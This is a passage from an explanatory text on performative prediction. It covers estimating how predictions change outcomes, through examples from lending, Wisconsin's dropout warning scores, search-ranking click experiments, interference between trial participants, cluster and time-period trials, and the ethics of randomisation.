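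This fails if the old model's predictions depend smoothly on the features and contain no randomness. Suppose x is a borrower's debt divided by annual income, and a bank's model predicts a default probability of ŷ = 0.2x. The true probability is 0.1x + 0.5ŷ, because the bank charges a higher interest rate when the prediction is higher. The bank observes a default rate of 0.2x, but two other explanations fit its records equally well.

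| Explanation of defaults | Under the present model | If the bank predicted 0 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1x + 0.5ŷ (the truth) | 0.2x | 0.1x |
| Debt alone: 0.2x | 0.2x | 0.2x |
| The prediction alone: ŷ | 0.2x | 0 |

More records would not help, because everybody with the same debt received the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reproduced the problem with census data on income and a simulated response. The learning program attributed everything to the prediction, as in the last row of the table. Its forecasts for a new model were worse than those of a program that did not use the logged predictions.

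The method can provably work in three situations. It is most reliable when the old predictions included some randomness. With the random changes of 5 points described above, the bank would need about 1,000 loans at each level to detect the difference in defaults. The result covers only predictions that the old model sometimes gave to similar people, so the bank would still be guessing about a prediction of 0.

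The method can also work when predictions come in a few categories. Borrowers just on either side of the line between "low risk" and "high risk" are nearly identical but pay different rates, so a jump in defaults at the line must come from the label. To apply the result to borrowers far from the line, the bank must assume that the label has the same effect on everybody.

In the third situation, the old model is more complicated than the real relationship. If debt itself affects defaults linearly, but the model's predictions curve upwards, any curve in the defaults must come from the predictions. This seems the least convincing of the three, because a model trained to be accurate will often have a curve because the defaults already had one.

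All three results assume that people do not change their features in response to the model, so they do not cover gaming. In the simulations, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually. A useful log would include the model's version, whether anybody saw the prediction and what they did in response.

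### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score for each middle school student's chance of graduating on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what the schools did in response. But the scores were kept, and their cutoffs made it possible to estimate the effect of the labels.

The system put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each score and compared this range with a cutoff of 0.785. Students whose whole range lay below the cutoff were labeled "high risk", and those whose range included it were labeled "moderate risk". A student who scored 0.754 was at high risk and one who scored 0.756 was at moderate risk, though their real prospects were probably the same. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023)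 compared the graduation rates of students just above and just below the line between the two labels, a method called regression discontinuity.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, also with an interval that included zero. The researchers had data on about 215,000 students, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be used in estimating the label's effect. The standard error was about 3.5 points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it was nearly 10 points or larger, and the results rule out neither zero benefit nor a large one.

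The system ranked students well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk, and the AUC was 0.80. But the scores were badly calibrated. White students who scored around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, as did non-White students who scored around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White classmates.

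Most of the error probably came from the model. Successful warnings could also explain why some students did better than predicted, but a benefit of 5 or even 12 points is far too small to account for a gap of 45, unless the warnings worked much better for students far below the line.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that finding at-risk students was never the main difficulty. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. For each model, they selected the 11% of students rated most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high-risk. About 61% of the students selected using all the features graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using only school and district data. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except for students already almost certain to graduate,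 then helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates, about 360 a year in a state with 65,000 students per grade.

The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. If it works best for the students in most trouble, the calculation understates the value of the individual scores. Help might instead work better for the students picked by school, who had higher attendance and test scores and so had less catching up to do. The school-based list overlooks struggling students in good schools, but it can be used to direct money to whole schools, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

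Trials elsewhere have found modest effects. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures in the same trial. A year was too short to measure effects on graduation.

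### Measuring the power of a search engine

In Wisconsin a single label may have changed a student's prospects by a few points. For a large platform, a regulator may want to know how much the firm could change people's behaviour if it tried. This is the firm's performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write as

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

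Here z(u) is a user's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. The investigator chooses what to measure, such as the hours people spend watching one type of video. Because P is the largest effect of any available action, the measured effect of one action gives a lower bound on P.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a bound for online search in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page each time a participant searched. This required no help from the search engines. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

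Google's first result normally got 43% of the clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, or 44% fewer clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. It got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with ads and shopping boxes than when it stayed first on a page without them. This last figure is less certain because it comes from the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box.

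Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. If a search engine learned its ranking from clicks alone, the clicks could therefore support several different rankings. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

The question arose in a European Commission case against Google, which ended in a €2.42 billion fine for favouring its own shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example of how their figures might apply. A rival shopping site gets 80% of its visitors through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. If the site loses 53% of those clicks when the results page changes, a fifth less than the largest measured effect, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

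This is good evidence that position has a large immediate effect, but the 30% figure is rough. The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email. The researchers also assumed that a rearranged page doesn't change how somebody uses the next one, and they made only small changes to keep that assumption reasonable. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. If Google made such a change permanent, people might learn to look further down the page.

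In the simple model of competition mentioned earlier, a monopolist has the most performative power and two firms with identical services have none. The monopolist has this power because applicants will spend up to the full value of its service to qualify. The result for two firms assumes that people always choose the firm that is better for them and that neither firm will adopt a rule that loses it money. Suppose two identical banks have competed until neither can lower its cutoff without losing money. If one raises its cutoff, applicants go to the other bank and have no reason to change their behaviour. Neither bank alone can therefore change what applicants do, although the cutoff they share may still lead applicants to pay for higher credit scores. The two-firm result fits search engines poorly, because users who don't notice that a link has moved on the page have no reason to switch.

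### When one person's treatment affects another

Trials that randomise individual people usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect anybody else. When it does, which is called interference, a useless system can look good. Suppose a school has 100 at-risk students and 20 tutors, and each tutor cuts one student's chance of dropping out by 30 percentage points. In a trial, counsellors see warnings for 50 of the students and assign all 20 tutors to that group. Its dropout rate is then 12 points lower than the other group's. But the tutors would have helped 20 students even without the warnings, so the school has as many dropouts as before.

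The Wisconsin estimate may have the same weakness. If counsellors took time away from students just above the line to help those just below it, some of the 4.8 points came from other students losing help.

Interference can also hide a real effect. If warned students who stay in school persuade their unwarned friends to stay, the unwarned group benefits too and the difference between the groups shrinks. In a market, one trader who tests a signal moves the price less than nine traders who all use it. Showing an election forecast to a few thousand voters reveals little about how donors and parties would react if everybody saw it.

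Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang distinguish between changing one person's prediction and replacing the model for everyone. They add that logged data can sometimes capture part of the influence between people, because if friends resemble one another, a person's own prediction also indicates what their friends were told.

### Trials by region or time period

A trial can avoid much of this interference by giving everybody in a region, or everybody during a certain period, the same treatment.

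| Unit that the trial randomises | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Outcomes that don't depend on how others are treated | Misleading when people compete or influence one another |
| Regions, such as towns or schools | Slow outcomes, such as graduation | Few units, and some people cross the boundaries |
| Time periods, such as weeks | Fast outcomes, such as traffic | Effects carry over into the next period |

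Randomising schools would solve the problem with the tutors if each school has its own, but it takes many more students because those at the same school resemble one another. If each school has m students and the correlation between two students' outcomes is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many students. The 73 schools in the 2014 trial had about 38,000 students, or 520 each. If ρ were only 0.02, they would provide as much information as about 3,300 independent students, less than half of the 7,200 needed to detect a fall in dropout from 31% to 28%.

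A trial by time period compares a whole market with itself at different times. The newspaper that forecasts petrol shortages could print 20% on some randomly chosen weekends and 40% on others. If the true probability of a shortage were 30% after the lower forecast and 40% after the higher one, as in the earlier example, the paper would need about 350 weekends with each forecast for 80% power, which would take more than 13 years. If it printed separate forecasts for 50 independent towns, 14 or 15 weekends in total would be enough. But drivers who fill up early one weekend may still have a full tank the next, so the paper would need to leave gaps between its forecasts.

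### The ethics of experiments and the alternatives

The newspaper would also have to print a figure it might suspect was wrong. Firms avoid randomising for several reasons, according to the paper on logged predictions, including users' welfare and the firms' own business interests. For a lender, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues regard as impractical under current regulation.

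A district can estimate in advance how much harm an experiment might do. If the warnings really cut dropout by 3 percentage points, hiding them from 3,600 students leads to about 108 extra dropouts, and hiding them from 2,100 leads to about 63. But without an experiment, the district may never learn whether the warnings work. Wisconsin ran its system for 11 years and still can't be sure that it helped anyone. A lottery is easiest to defend when there is too little help to go round. If a school has 20 tutors for 40 equally at-risk students, some students will miss out however the tutors are assigned, and a lottery at least lets the school find out whether tutoring works.

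Where an institution refuses to randomise, cutoffs like Wisconsin's are probably the best substitute, though they show the effect only on people near the line. Measurement error can also help, because two equally able students may get different exam scores by luck, and therefore different predictions. This method requires a good estimate of how much luck affects the exam scores. The Wisconsin researchers also tried a version of the logging method. They checked whether the system's scores helped to predict graduation once all the other features were known, and the result was again inconclusive.

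A bank can also measure how borrowers respond to its predictions when it replaces its model. Suppose the new model lowers the predictions for one group of borrowers from 25% to 15%, and their default rate falls from 24% to 20%. For another group the predictions stay the same, and defaults rise from 10% to 11%. If the economy affected both groups equally, defaults in the first group would have risen by 1 point without the change, so the lower predictions reduced them by 5 points rather than 4. The bank can't test that assumption directly, but it can check whether default rates in the two groups rose and fell together before it changed the model.
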